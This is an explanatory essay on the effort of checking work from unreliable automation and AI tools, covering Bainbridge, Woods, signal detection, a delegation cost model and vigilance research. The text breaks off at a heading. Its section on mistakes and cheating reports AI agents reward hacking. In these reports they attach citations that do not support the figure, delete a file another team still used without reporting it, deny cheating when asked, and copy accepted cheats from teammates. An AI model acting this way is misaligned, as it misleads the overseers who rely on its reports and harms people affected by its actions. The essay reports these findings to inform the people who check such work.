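# The Cognitive Cost of Verifying Outputs from Systems You Cannot Fully Trust

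## From doing the work to checking it

Verification means checking whether an output is correct and fit for its purpose before relying on it. The verification cost is the time, attention and effort this takes, including any repair and rechecking after an error is found. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, encountered this problem decades ago in cockpits, power stations and chemical plants. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, has since brought it into offices.

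In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh describes an executive assistant who drafts itineraries and briefings with AI tools. The assistant has caught enough problems in the drafts that she now sets aside time to check them for inaccuracies and bias. Suppose one of these drafts is a ten-page report that she must approve before her employer takes it into a meeting. Most of it is right, but if a figure is wrong, her employer will ask her about it.

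Her drafting tool is unreliable automation, meaning it does the task correctly most of the time but fails at moments she cannot predict. Feigh compares such a tool to a very fast, polished intern who hands in good and bad work in the same confident voice. Supervisory control is an older engineering term for an arrangement like hers, in which a machine does the work and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines it as "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes" that otherwise run automatically.

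### How operators became monitors

The change from acting to monitoring took decades. Sheridan's *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* divides 1940 to 1985 into three phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls. They then modelled the operator as part of a closed loop with the machine. In the last phase, engineers used computers to support the operator's decisions and sometimes to carry them out.

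Automation took over more and more of the operator's tasks, but the operator's job did not shrink by the same amount. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, describe earlier research in which pilots were given automation to detect nearby air traffic and spent the effort it saved on supervising and understanding it. When paper mill operators moved from the plant floor into control rooms, they had to learn a new job, and they lost the smells and sounds that had helped them notice problems.

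### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, is the classic account of how automation affects the operator. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people expected. Designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable and inefficient, but they make errors of their own, which later cause operating problems. They also can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody chose to suit a person's abilities.

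What remains is mostly two jobs: watching that the automation works, and taking over when it does not.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, in as few actions as possible, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than average. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall what they use often and come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would have no way to acquire. Operators who only monitor also lack a current picture of the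 plant. Manual operators sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one.

Monitoring an automated system is harder than it sounds, because attention to a display on which little happens declines with time. Designers add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge thought another problem was more serious. The company installed the automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". A computer applies its rules faster, and to more variables, than anyone can follow in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement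 was inadequate, it is hard to see what basis the operator has for that judgement.

Only some of this applies to the assistant and her report. The impossibility depends partly on time pressure, and Bainbridge concluded that people working without it can be impressive problem solvers. A report does not change while someone reads it, so the assistant can open a source or redo a sum. The loss of practice applies more closely. If she stops writing briefings, she also stops doing the reading that told her what a correct one would contain. Bainbridge's paper argues from scattered studies and does not estimate how fast or how far such skills decline. But a later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, examined case studies from three domains and found that the ironies remained, though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

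Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training their operators.

### Woods's double bind

Bainbridge's operators lose the ability to intervene, and Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, examined what happens to their authority. He imagined a computer consultant of the kind AI developers were then building. The program prompts the user for data, works out a solution and perhaps offers a justification. The user then accepts or overrides the solution. The designers consider the program a success if its solutions are usually correct. The user is left to enter data and filter out bad answers.

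The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the machine. Woods doubted that users have much real authority in practice, because a user who took no part in the reasoning can only accept or reject the result. He expected people to go to one of two extremes. Some would always reject the machine's answer, finding or inventing reasons to distrust it. Others would stop judging its answers, because the consequences of wrongly overriding it would be too serious for them. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double bind. Referral to a human specialist normally avoids it, because the specialist takes over both the decision and the responsibility.

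The consultant was hypothetical, but Woods cited earlier reports of the same dilemma among users of simpler decision aids and operators of automated plants. He also quoted a complaint from circuit design about a program that lays out a chip but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer has to finish the job without knowing why the program put anything where it did, and ends up rethinking the whole problem.

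Unlike Woods's user, the executive assistant can correct one paragraph and keep the rest. This makes her dilemma much less severe, but she still has to find the bad paragraph first, and under a deadline she may go back to accepting or rejecting the whole.

Simkute and colleagues applied these ideas to generative AI by comparing the older automation research with early user studies of AI tools. They traced lost productivity to a shift from producing work to evaluating it, unhelpful changes to workflows, interruptions, and a tendency for easy tasks to get easier while hard ones get harder. Much of their evidence comes from programmers using Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types. In one experiment they review, programmers using Copilot failed to complete their tasks more often than programmers using ordinary autocomplete, and the Copilot users who finished were no faster. The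 experimenters attributed this to the effort of judging whether the suggestions were correct. A participant in another study said that an error was harder to see in generated code than it would have been in their own code.

The speed measurements are out of date, because the tools of 2022 offered lines and blocks of code, while the AI agents of 2026 carry out whole tasks on their own. The participant's remark is less dated. Someone who writes something comes to understand it while working, much as Bainbridge's manual operators did, but someone who receives it finished has to gain that understanding by examining it.

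### Hits, misses and false alarms

Woods noted that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. He suggested studying the question with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well a checker can tell good work from bad and how readily the checker objects to it.

In an example with invented numbers, two checkers each review the same 100 AI-drafted reports, 10 of which are faulty. A hit is an error caught, a miss is an error overlooked, and a false alarm is a sound report wrongly flagged.

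| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 10 faulty reports) | 8 | 5 |
| Misses | 2 | 5 |
| False alarms (of 90 sound reports) | 11 | 2 |
| Sound reports passed | 79 | 88 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Criterion, c | 0.2 | 1.0 |

A looks like the sharper reader, with eight errors caught against five. In fact the two are equally good at telling faulty reports from sound ones. The theory assumes that each report leaves the checker with some degree of suspicion. Sound reports produce a bell curve of suspicion around a low average, and faulty ones produce a bell curve of the same width around a higher average. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

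d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For A, the hit rate of 0.80 gives 0.84 and the false-alarm rate of 11/90 gives −1.16, so d′ is 2.0. For B, the hit rate of 0.50 gives 0 and the false-alarm rate of 2/90 gives −2.01, so d′ is again 2.0.

They differ in their criterion, the amount of evidence each requires before reporting an error. The usual measure, c, is minus the average of the same two z values, and a higher c means the checker requires more evidence. B is the conservative one. Here "conservative" describes a checker who reports an error only when fairly sure, though in everyday speech it might describe one who flags anything doubtful.

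If B's manager tells B to be more careful and B responds only by flagging more reports, B will perform like A, catching three more errors but sending back nine more sound reports. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Catching more errors without sending back more sound work requires higher sensitivity, which can come, for example, from more knowledge of the subject, more time, or a draft that is easier to check.

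The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of any of this. A judges 87 of the 100 reports correctly and B judges 93, but someone who signs all 100 without opening them gets 90 right, more than A. Of Woods's two extremes, the user who rejects everything catches all 10 errors but raises 90 false alarms, while the user who accepts everything raises none but misses all 10 errors. Neither pattern shows whether the user could tell a good answer from a bad one.

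### Mistakes and cheating

Bainbridge and Woods wrote about machines that people could not fully trust because they sometimes failed or gave wrong answers. AI agents have added another reason for distrust, which is that they sometimes cheat by satisfying the checks on a task while violating its intent. Researchers call this reward hacking.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so small gaps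 between the leading models mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too wide to be noise. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to measure cheating, so the rates are better for comparing models than for predicting how many of an office's reports have something wrong with them.

In one of the scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Anyone who checked only the free space would have recorded a success.

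Honest mistakes occur without regard to how anyone will check the work. The assistant can therefore catch a fair share of them by reading with some knowledge of the subject, redoing a few sums and opening a sample of the sources, and she can infer something about the rest from the sample. Now suppose her office requires a citation for every figure, and an agent that has found no source for one figure attaches a plausible document that does not contain it. The report passes because the agent fitted the work to the rule. In the table's terms, this lowers d′ by making faulty reports look more like sound ones. Applying the same check more strictly will not raise d′ again. She needs a different check, such as opening the cited document, reading the record of what the agent did, or running a test that the agent could not see.

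Asking an agent whether it cheated is a weak substitute for checking its work. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Sampling is also less useful when agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Faults that spread like this cluster, so a clean sample from one group of agents is weak evidence about the next.

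The finished report will often not show which kind of fault it contains. Faults can be hidden even without cheating. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a developing failure by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The record of an agent's actions is usually better evidence than its report, but it takes more work to read and is not conclusive. NIST, the US standards institute, searched such records for cheating with an automated tool and had people confirm each case the tool reported, but still warned that the search could have missed some.

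## What checking costs and when delegation pays

The executive assistant could open every source behind her ten-page report, or read the whole record of what the agent did. Either would take far longer than reading the report, and she has other work. How much she should check depends on how often the drafts are wrong and what happens when she misses an error.

### The parts of the cost

She first has to decide what to check. The report may contain sixty figures, names and dates, all in the same confident prose. She could check the figures her employer is most likely to quote, the claims that surprise her, or a random sample, but each choice leaves some claims unchecked. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who looked up information with chatbots, found that some participants accepted answers unchecked even though they had fact-checking tools. Others asked the same chatbot to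 confirm its answer, which is quick but misses the error if the chatbot repeats it.

The assistant then has to search for errors without knowing whether there are any or what form they would take, such as a wrong figure or a missing paragraph. Someone looking for lost keys at least knows what the keys look like and that they are somewhere.

That makes it hard to know when to stop checking. Karen Feigh points out in an article from The Conversation, republished by the Kansas Press Association, that people usually know when something they are creating is finished, or at least good enough. But a checker who has found nothing after twenty minutes may have a sound report, or may have missed an error.

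If she does find an error, she has to correct the figure, look for other places where the report relied on it, and check the correction. If she sends the draft back to the tool, the new version may have new faults. Feigh cites research on AI-generated suggestions in which people were less likely to fix a mistake when the fix took more work.

Software engineers also have to fit the result into the rest of the program, because code that is correct by itself can still clash with it. In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Garousi (2026) defines the oversight burden as the effort to review, validate, repair and integrate what AI produces. Garousi argues that this burden grows faster than the size of the request. An engineer can quickly check one test of one payment function, but checking the complete backend of a shopping cart means examining many files and design choices. The column draws on eight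 sources, seven of them by practitioners, and on Garousi's own projects, so it is better evidence of what engineers complain about than of how much time they lose.

Feigh sorts the burdens of checking into cognitive, time and motivational ones. The cognitive burden comes from deciding what to check, how, and when to stop, and it is greater when AI helps people produce work they could not evaluate on their own. The time burden comes from repeatedly correcting and rechecking. The motivational burden is easier to overlook. An hour of checking may change nothing, without the visible progress that writing produces, and if the tool is usually right, the checks start to feel like wasted effort.

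The same check can also be much harder for one person than for another. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists what slows people down in places with few resources: intermittent connections, expensive mobile data, few local reference works, and journals behind paywalls. If the assistant's office has no subscription to the journal her report cites, a two-minute check could take an afternoon.

### A model of the decision

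A simple model puts all of this into minutes of the assistant's time.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | time to do the task unaided |
| G | time to prompt the tool and wait |
| V | time to check the draft |
| R | time to repair an error and recheck |
| p | chance that the draft contains an error |
| h | chance that the check catches an error that is there |
| L | cost of an uncaught error |
| p₀ | chance of an error in her own unaided work |

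L is the hardest term to estimate because it measures an embarrassing meeting or a bad decision in minutes. She could estimate it by asking herself how many minutes of extra work she would accept to be sure of avoiding the error.

If she writes the report herself, the expected cost is T + p₀·L. If she delegates and checks, she always pays G and V. With probability p·h there is an error and she catches it, so she also pays R. With probability p(1−h) there is an error and she misses it, so she pays L. Delegation with checking therefore beats working unaided when

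G + V + p·h·R + p(1−h)·L < T + p₀·L

She can also delegate and skip the check, which costs G + p·L. If she subtracts the cost of checked delegation from that, G drops out, and checking pays when

p·h·(L − R) > V

The left side is the value of the check. Each error caught saves L but takes R to repair. If R exceeds L, finding the error gains nothing, which may explain some of the unfixed mistakes in the research that Feigh cites.

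In this invented example, writing the report takes 60 minutes, prompting takes 5, a repair takes 30, an uncaught error wastes 120, and 5% of the reports the assistant writes herself contain an error. Writing the report herself then takes 60 + 0.05 × 120 = 66 minutes on average, including time lost to errors.

Suppose first that the subject is familiar. A check takes 15 minutes, 20% of drafts contain an error, and she catches 80% of those. Delegating and checking takes an average of 5 + 15 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 120 = 29.6 minutes, less than half the time needed to write the report herself. But the check takes 15 minutes and saves an average of only 0.2 × 0.8 × 90 = 14.4. Skipping it brings the total down slightly, to 29 minutes, even though one report in five then goes out with an error, instead of one in 25.

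On an unfamiliar subject, a check takes 50 minutes, 30% of drafts contain an error, and she catches only 60% of them. Delegating and checking now takes an average of 5 + 50 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 120 = 74.8 minutes, so she would have done better to write the report herself. Sending the draft out unread takes even less time, an average of 41 minutes. That result is alarming, and it holds only if 120 minutes really accounts for all the harm an error does.

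Raising L to 600 changes both answers:

| Expected cost in minutes | Familiar, L = 120 | Familiar, L = 600 | Unfamiliar, L = 120 | Unfamiliar, L = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write it herself | 66 | 90 | 66 | 90 |
| Delegate and check | 29.6 | 48.8 | 74.8 | 132.4 |
| Delegate, no check | 29 | 125 | 41 | 185 |

On the familiar subject, the check is now worth 91.2 minutes and still takes 15, so she should do it. Checking is worthwhile once L passes about 124 minutes. On the unfamiliar subject, checked delegation is never the best option. Using the draft unread is best when L is below 220 minutes, and above that she should write the report herself.

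The difference comes from the errors that checking misses. After checking, 4% of drafts on the familiar subject and 12% on the unfamiliar one still contain an error, compared with 5% of her own work. When an error has very serious consequences, the time saved hardly matters, and the choice depends mainly on whether p(1−h), the error rate after checking, is below p₀, the error rate in her own work.

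The same arithmetic shows when to stop checking. Suppose she checks a draft on the familiar subject and finds nothing. The chance that it contains an error has fallen from 20% to 0.04/0.84, or about 4.8%. If a second pass would again catch 80% of errors, it is worth about 3 minutes when L is 120 and about 22 minutes when L is 600. When L is 600, she should read the draft again and then stop, because a third pass would be worth less than 5 minutes. These figures overstate the value of rereading, since she is likely to overlook the same error again, so a different kind of check would help her more.

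People do seem to weigh effort in roughly this way. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier work in which people relied less on AI suggestions when verifying one took less mental effort than solving the task.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice more fully. The worker decides how much effort to put into checking, and each additional unit of effort catches fewer errors and costs more than the last. A worker who finds an error redoes the whole task and may get it wrong again. As above, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an AI error, times the chance of catching it, times the net gain from redoing the task, exceeds the cost of the check.

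In this model, the worker's best choice is to work by hand, delegate without checking, or delegate and check, depending on how efficiently the worker does the task and how reliably they catch errors. A mixture is never better, because the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work delegated. As a result, two workers with almost the same skills can end up with opposite habits. When Huang and colleagues added a penalty that grows with heavy delegation, the switch between options became gradual, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

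### When someone else bears the loss

The assistant and her employer may disagree about L. Suppose an error on the familiar subject loses her 120 minutes and loses him 600. When she uses the tool and skips the check, her expected loss falls from 66 minutes, when she wrote the reports herself, to 29. With his L, it rises from 90 minutes to 125. The tool leaves him worse off even though her reasoning is sound.

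Huang and colleagues prove that this can happen to workers who have no bias and know exactly how accurate the AI is. Surprisingly, they find that a worker who gets somewhat better at checking may produce worse output, by switching from manual work to delegation before the checks are good enough to protect the employer. A more capable AI can also make the output worse, because it leads weak checkers to delegate work that they would have done better themselves.

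One remedy in the paper is for the employer to reward checking where the employer can observe it. In the example, a tiny reward would be enough, because the assistant loses only 0.6 of a minute by checking, while her employer gains 76 minutes.

The paper also fits the model to real chest X-ray readings by 33 clinicians. For one clinician with 38 cases, it counts a reading as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 44.7% right alone, the AI got 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output got 39.5% in about a third less time. From this, the paper infers that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The sample is too small to support that estimate, because 36.8% of 38 is 14 cases and 39.5% is 15, so the 9% depends on a difference of one X-ray. The paper presents the result as a demonstration of how to estimate the model's quantities, not as a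 test of the theory.

In practice, the loss often falls on someone who never chose to use the tool. *AI Debt* compares unvalidated AI work to borrowing in which one person runs up the debt and another frequently pays it, and reviews evidence from fields including legal practice, education and academic publishing. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, found that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. Some were probably right to, since many outputs are not worth 15 minutes of checking, but others were not. Lockey and Gillespie mention Deloitte Australia, which apologised after an A$440,000 report it had prepared for the federal government turned out to contain several AI-generated errors.

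### Checking compared with producing

All of this assumes that V is much smaller than T. For some tasks, checking is clearly easier than producing. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve, but checking a finished one only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand means trying each prime from 2 up to 89, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

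These tasks all have a short, complete list of conditions for a correct answer. The checker can test every condition without knowing how anyone found the answer. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, whether or not it can find them quickly.

Suppose a tool writes a literature review with 40 citations. Looking up whether each cited paper exists might take a minute per paper, or 40 minutes in total. Checking whether each paper supports the sentence that cites it requires reading the relevant part, which would take nearly seven hours at ten minutes per paper. The checker can't tell from the review alone whether it omits an important study, so they have to search the literature again, which is much of the work the tool was supposed to save.

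Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana (2026), in *Do Employees Double-Check AI?*, designed an experiment that includes two of these layers. Participants receive a literature review with faults such as fabricated citations and misleading conclusions, and the software logs what they do to verify it. The researchers expect that whether a sceptical employee checks will depend on the employee's ability to verify and on time pressure. Logging is a good idea because people may not report their own checking accurately.

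A legal brief has the same structure. A clerk can quickly confirm that a cited case exists, but has to read the case to know whether it supports the argument. To know whether the brief omits an opposing ruling, the clerk has to research the question from scratch, whereas the person who writes the brief comes across that ruling while looking for helpful ones. So for briefs and literature reviews, shallow checks are easier than producing the work, but this advantage shrinks as the checks go deeper.

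How well someone can check an output also depends on what they already know. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* separates two problems for users who cannot verify what they receive. They may not know what a good answer would look like, and they may not recognise a failure or be able to diagnose it. In the model, these users have a low h however long V is. Checking a sudoku needs no such background because the rules fit in a sentence.

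Feigh goes further and argues that verifying is a different task from creating, and no simpler. The psychological studies she cites support a narrower claim.

In *The Generation Effect* (1978), Slamecka and Graf gave students cards with pairs of words. Some students saw both words, such as "rapid" and "fast", while others saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to produce a synonym. In all five experiments, people remembered the words better when they had produced them, and in the first they were also more confident about the ones they recognised. Bertsch and colleagues pooled 86 studies in *The generation effect* (2007) and found an advantage of 0.40 of a standard deviation, though its size varied a good deal with the kind of task.

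The effect is real, but the students in the 1978 experiments didn't check anything. They read or completed single words, and the researchers tested their memory, not their ability to spot mistakes. In the third experiment, the researchers also found no advantage for the cue words, which every student only read. For the assistant, the research is more relevant to what happens after the check. She will probably remember less of a report she only read than of one she wrote, which matters when her employer asks her in the meeting where a figure came from. The model counts the 60 minutes of writing only as time spent and leaves out what she learned while writing.

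Feigh makes the same claim about understanding, and the study she cites for it could even be good news for checkers. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues had 14 eighth-grade pupils read a passage on the circulation of the blood and explain each sentence to themselves. Ten other pupils read the passage twice, to make the time roughly equal. The pupils who explained improved more from the pre-test to the post-test. All of those who explained the most ended up understanding correctly how the circulation works, while many of the others did not.

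The study compares two ways of reading a passage that none of the pupils wrote, and it suggests that someone who receives a finished text can understand it well by working through it. The assistant could do the same with her report, stopping at each claim to ask why it should be true. This would make V longer, and the study had 24 pupils and tested learning, so it doesn't show how many more errors she would catch.

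Text that is easy to read may also seem truer, which would be a problem for anyone checking the smooth prose of an AI tool. Reber and Schwarz, in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), showed 229 undergraduates statements that a certain city is in a certain country. The students judged statements true more often when the text was in a colour that stood out clearly from the white background.

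That result has not held up well. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* reports two online studies in which people read the high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them, and a meta-analysis in the same paper suggests that the colour effect is less robust than researchers had thought. Colour contrast is also very different from good prose. Familiarity may be the more relevant danger. *The Moses illusion*, named after people's tendency to answer how many animals Moses took on the ark without noticing that it should be Noah, cites numerous studies in which people more readily accepted familiar statements as true. A wrong figure in a familiar-sounding sentence could therefore go unnoticed, but these experiments do not show whether fluent AI writing in particular lowers h.

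### What the model leaves out

The inequalities have no term for false alarms. If the assistant wrongly doubts one sound draft in ten and spends 30 minutes looking into each, that adds an average of 0.8 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.4 minutes per report on the familiar subject. This is a small addition, but when L is 120, the check was already not quite worth doing without it.

The model also treats V and h as constants, which assumes that a person checks the tenth report of the afternoon as quickly and as accurately as the first. Garousi describes engineers who make more small decisions per task when they use AI, and who keep switching between prompting and reviewing. A tired checker may take longer, catch fewer errors, or both. Even a rested checker tends to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a better tool can lower h as it lowers p.

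The skill loss that Bainbridge described develops over months. If the assistant gets out of practice, T and p₀ go up and h goes down. Delegating may still be the best choice each morning, even if doing it repeatedly makes her worse at writing reports and at checking them. A model that considers one task at a time leaves out this cumulative effect.

The model also leaves out colleagues. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who copy the habits they see around them. When unverified use of AI was visible, verification collapsed, and making checks easier did not fix this because the social influence remained. Making verification itself highly visible brought almost everyone back to checking. These workers were simulated, and there are no data yet on how strongly real workers copy each other, but the results are a reason to doubt that lowering V will always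 be enough.

The values of p and h are the hardest gap to fill, because the assistant sees only the errors she catches. Suppose she finds errors in 16 of every 100 drafts. That would happen in the familiar case, where 20% of drafts are faulty and she catches 80% of the faults, but also if 40% are faulty and she catches 40% of them.

This does not affect whether she should check, because the value of a check depends only on p·h, which is 16% either way. It matters a great deal for whether she should delegate, since 4 reports in 100 go out with an error in the first case and 24 in the second. With L at 600, checked delegation averages 48.8 minutes in the first case and 168.8 in the second, including the loss from missed errors, compared with 90 for writing the report herself. Her routine checks would find errors equally often in both cases, so to tell them apart she would have to check a few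 randomly chosen drafts against every source, including drafts she has already passed.

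## How attention declines with time spent monitoring

People detect fewer rare signals the longer they monitor for them. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have studied it since the 1940s, mostly in people who watch a display or listen for a sound. Similarly, an assistant who spends an afternoon checking AI drafts may catch 80% of the errors at two o'clock and a smaller share at four.

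The vigilance decrement is easily confused with tiredness, low arousal or boredom. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) separates the terms by whether attention is directed at anything. Arousal is the body's general level of wakefulness and has no particular object, whereas vigilance is directed at one kind of rare event. Someone can therefore be wide awake and still miss the event while thinking about something else. Lack of sleep makes the decline worse, but on demanding tasks it can begin within a few minutes, too soon for ordinary tiredness to explain. Boredom is a feeling about the task, and some theories treat it as a cause of the decline, but a bored monitor who keeps catching every event has no vigilance decrement.

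### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen used radar to look for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

Mackworth designed a test that reproduced the monotony of the job. For two hours, observers watched a clock-like hand move in regular steps around a blank white face and had to report its occasional double jumps. Detection fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. In later experiments with other tasks, the loss was typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. These figures describe groups, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals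 rarely follow such a smooth curve.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, while urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. The effect of the telephone call is surprising because the call gave observers so little rest.

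### What makes the decline worse

In most of these experiments, people watch a stream of similar events for signals, such as slightly brighter flashes among ordinary ones. When the stream speeds up, people detect fewer signals, take longer to respond, and usually decline more steeply. This happens even if the proportion of signals stays the same, so each event the monitor has to inspect and dismiss seems to make performance worse. Irregular timing also hurts performance, probably because the monitor can no longer rest between events.

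Faint and brief signals are harder to detect, and people detect them less consistently. In one experiment, researchers turned up the volume of a series of sounds halfway through, and listeners caught more signals for the rest of the session. People also do better when signals come at regular intervals than when they could come at any moment. When signals can appear in several places, people favour the most likely places and do worse overall.

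Memory load is the other main factor. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Raja Parasuraman in which some people listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so they could judge each burst on its own. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual, which meant comparing it with the usual loudness from memory. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Sensitivity fell only in the group that did the memory task at the faster rate.

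In 1995, See and colleagues challenged that result. They pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority, with an average effect size of 0.71. Sensitivity fell even in tasks where events came slowly and people had no standard to remember, though only eight conditions were of this kind.

### Missing a signal or declining to report it

A monitor who reports fewer signals may have lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that the detection rate alone cannot distinguish between the two, and that many common tasks produce too few false alarms to measure either reliably. The monitor may also sometimes stop paying attention altogether, which researchers call a lapse.

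Lapses of attention can look like a loss of sensitivity and a shift in criterion. Suppose an attentive observer reports 80% of signals and wrongly reports 2% of other events, which gives a sensitivity, d′, of 2.9 and a criterion, c, of 0.6. Later, she stops paying attention for a quarter of the time and reports nothing during those lapses. Her hits fall to 60% and her false alarms to 1.5%, so her d′ is now 2.4 and her c is 1.0. She appears to have become less sensitive and more conservative, but her performance while she is paying attention has not changed.

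To separate the three, researchers vary the strength of the signal and plot how often people report it at each strength, which gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. If sensitivity falls, the curve becomes less steep, because people are worse at telling weak signals from strong ones. A stricter criterion moves the whole curve towards stronger signals. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because people miss even obvious signals.

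McCarley and Yamani first used this method on the vigilance decrement in 2021 and found all three changes. Román-Caballero and colleagues then applied it to a larger set of data and found evidence of lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. McCarley and colleagues (2026, cited by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026, in *Advances in vigilance research*) have since reported changes in bias, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity. These later results make a general loss of sensitivity seem doubtful. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule it out for every task, and they want researchers to repeat the older comparisons between tasks with methods whose results are not distorted by lapses.

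How a manager can reduce missed errors depends on why checkers miss them. If a checker has become reluctant to flag doubtful items, new instructions about what to flag might help. If the checker's mind wandered for two pages, rereading those pages later should help, because the checker was able to recognise the error. Neither would help much if the checker could not recognise the error.

### Why people stop noticing

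The best-known explanation, set out by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews in 2008, is that monitoring is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource that only rest restores. Two findings support this view. The decline is often steeper when the signals are harder to distinguish, and people commonly report stress and fatigue after a vigilance task. But critics complain that the resource is rarely defined. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, add that the theory does not easily explain how quickly performance drops, or how quickly a brief break or a change of task can restore it.

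Underload theories assume the opposite, that monitoring is too dull to hold anyone's attention, so the mind wanders and the person carries on mechanically. People report more off-task thoughts as a session continues, and some perform better when experimenters make the task more varied or add a second one. However, boredom is a poor explanation for declines on complex and engaging tasks.

Other researchers think people's mental capacity stays the same, but they gradually use less of it on the task. Some think this happens because people's control over their attention weakens. Others propose the opportunity-cost model, in which people keep comparing the task, mostly without realising it, with other things they could be thinking about, and their attention shifts to those things as the task goes on without any reward.

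The criterion may also shift because observers learn how rare signals are. They often begin by expecting more signals than there are. As they learn the true rate, they report less often, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals. An analysis of 30 published studies, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, supported this explanation. On this account, part of the decline occurs because observers correct a mistaken expectation, not because their attention fails. The explanation does not account for why people sometimes miss obvious signals.

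Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, directly tested the idea of an exhausted resource. They had 595 students watch for a zero among letter Ds and backward Ds, each shown for 40 milliseconds. The task lasted nine minutes and was split into five blocks, with ten-second pauses between them. During each pause, half the students saw their accuracy score for the block they had just finished, and the others saw only a countdown.

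d′ fell by an average of 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it. The authors argue that a score might persuade people to try harder but cannot restore exhausted capacity, so the students without feedback must have had capacity they were not using. This is a strong argument against simple exhaustion, at least over nine minutes. It is weaker evidence about a two-hour watch, or about most monitoring work, where targets are far rarer than the one in six items used here. Part of the difference came from an early improvement in the feedback group after the first score appeared.

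Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains the decline in attention, and that motivation, mind wandering, control of attention and the environment all contribute. That seems right, given how many things make the decline better or worse.

### From radar screens to drafts

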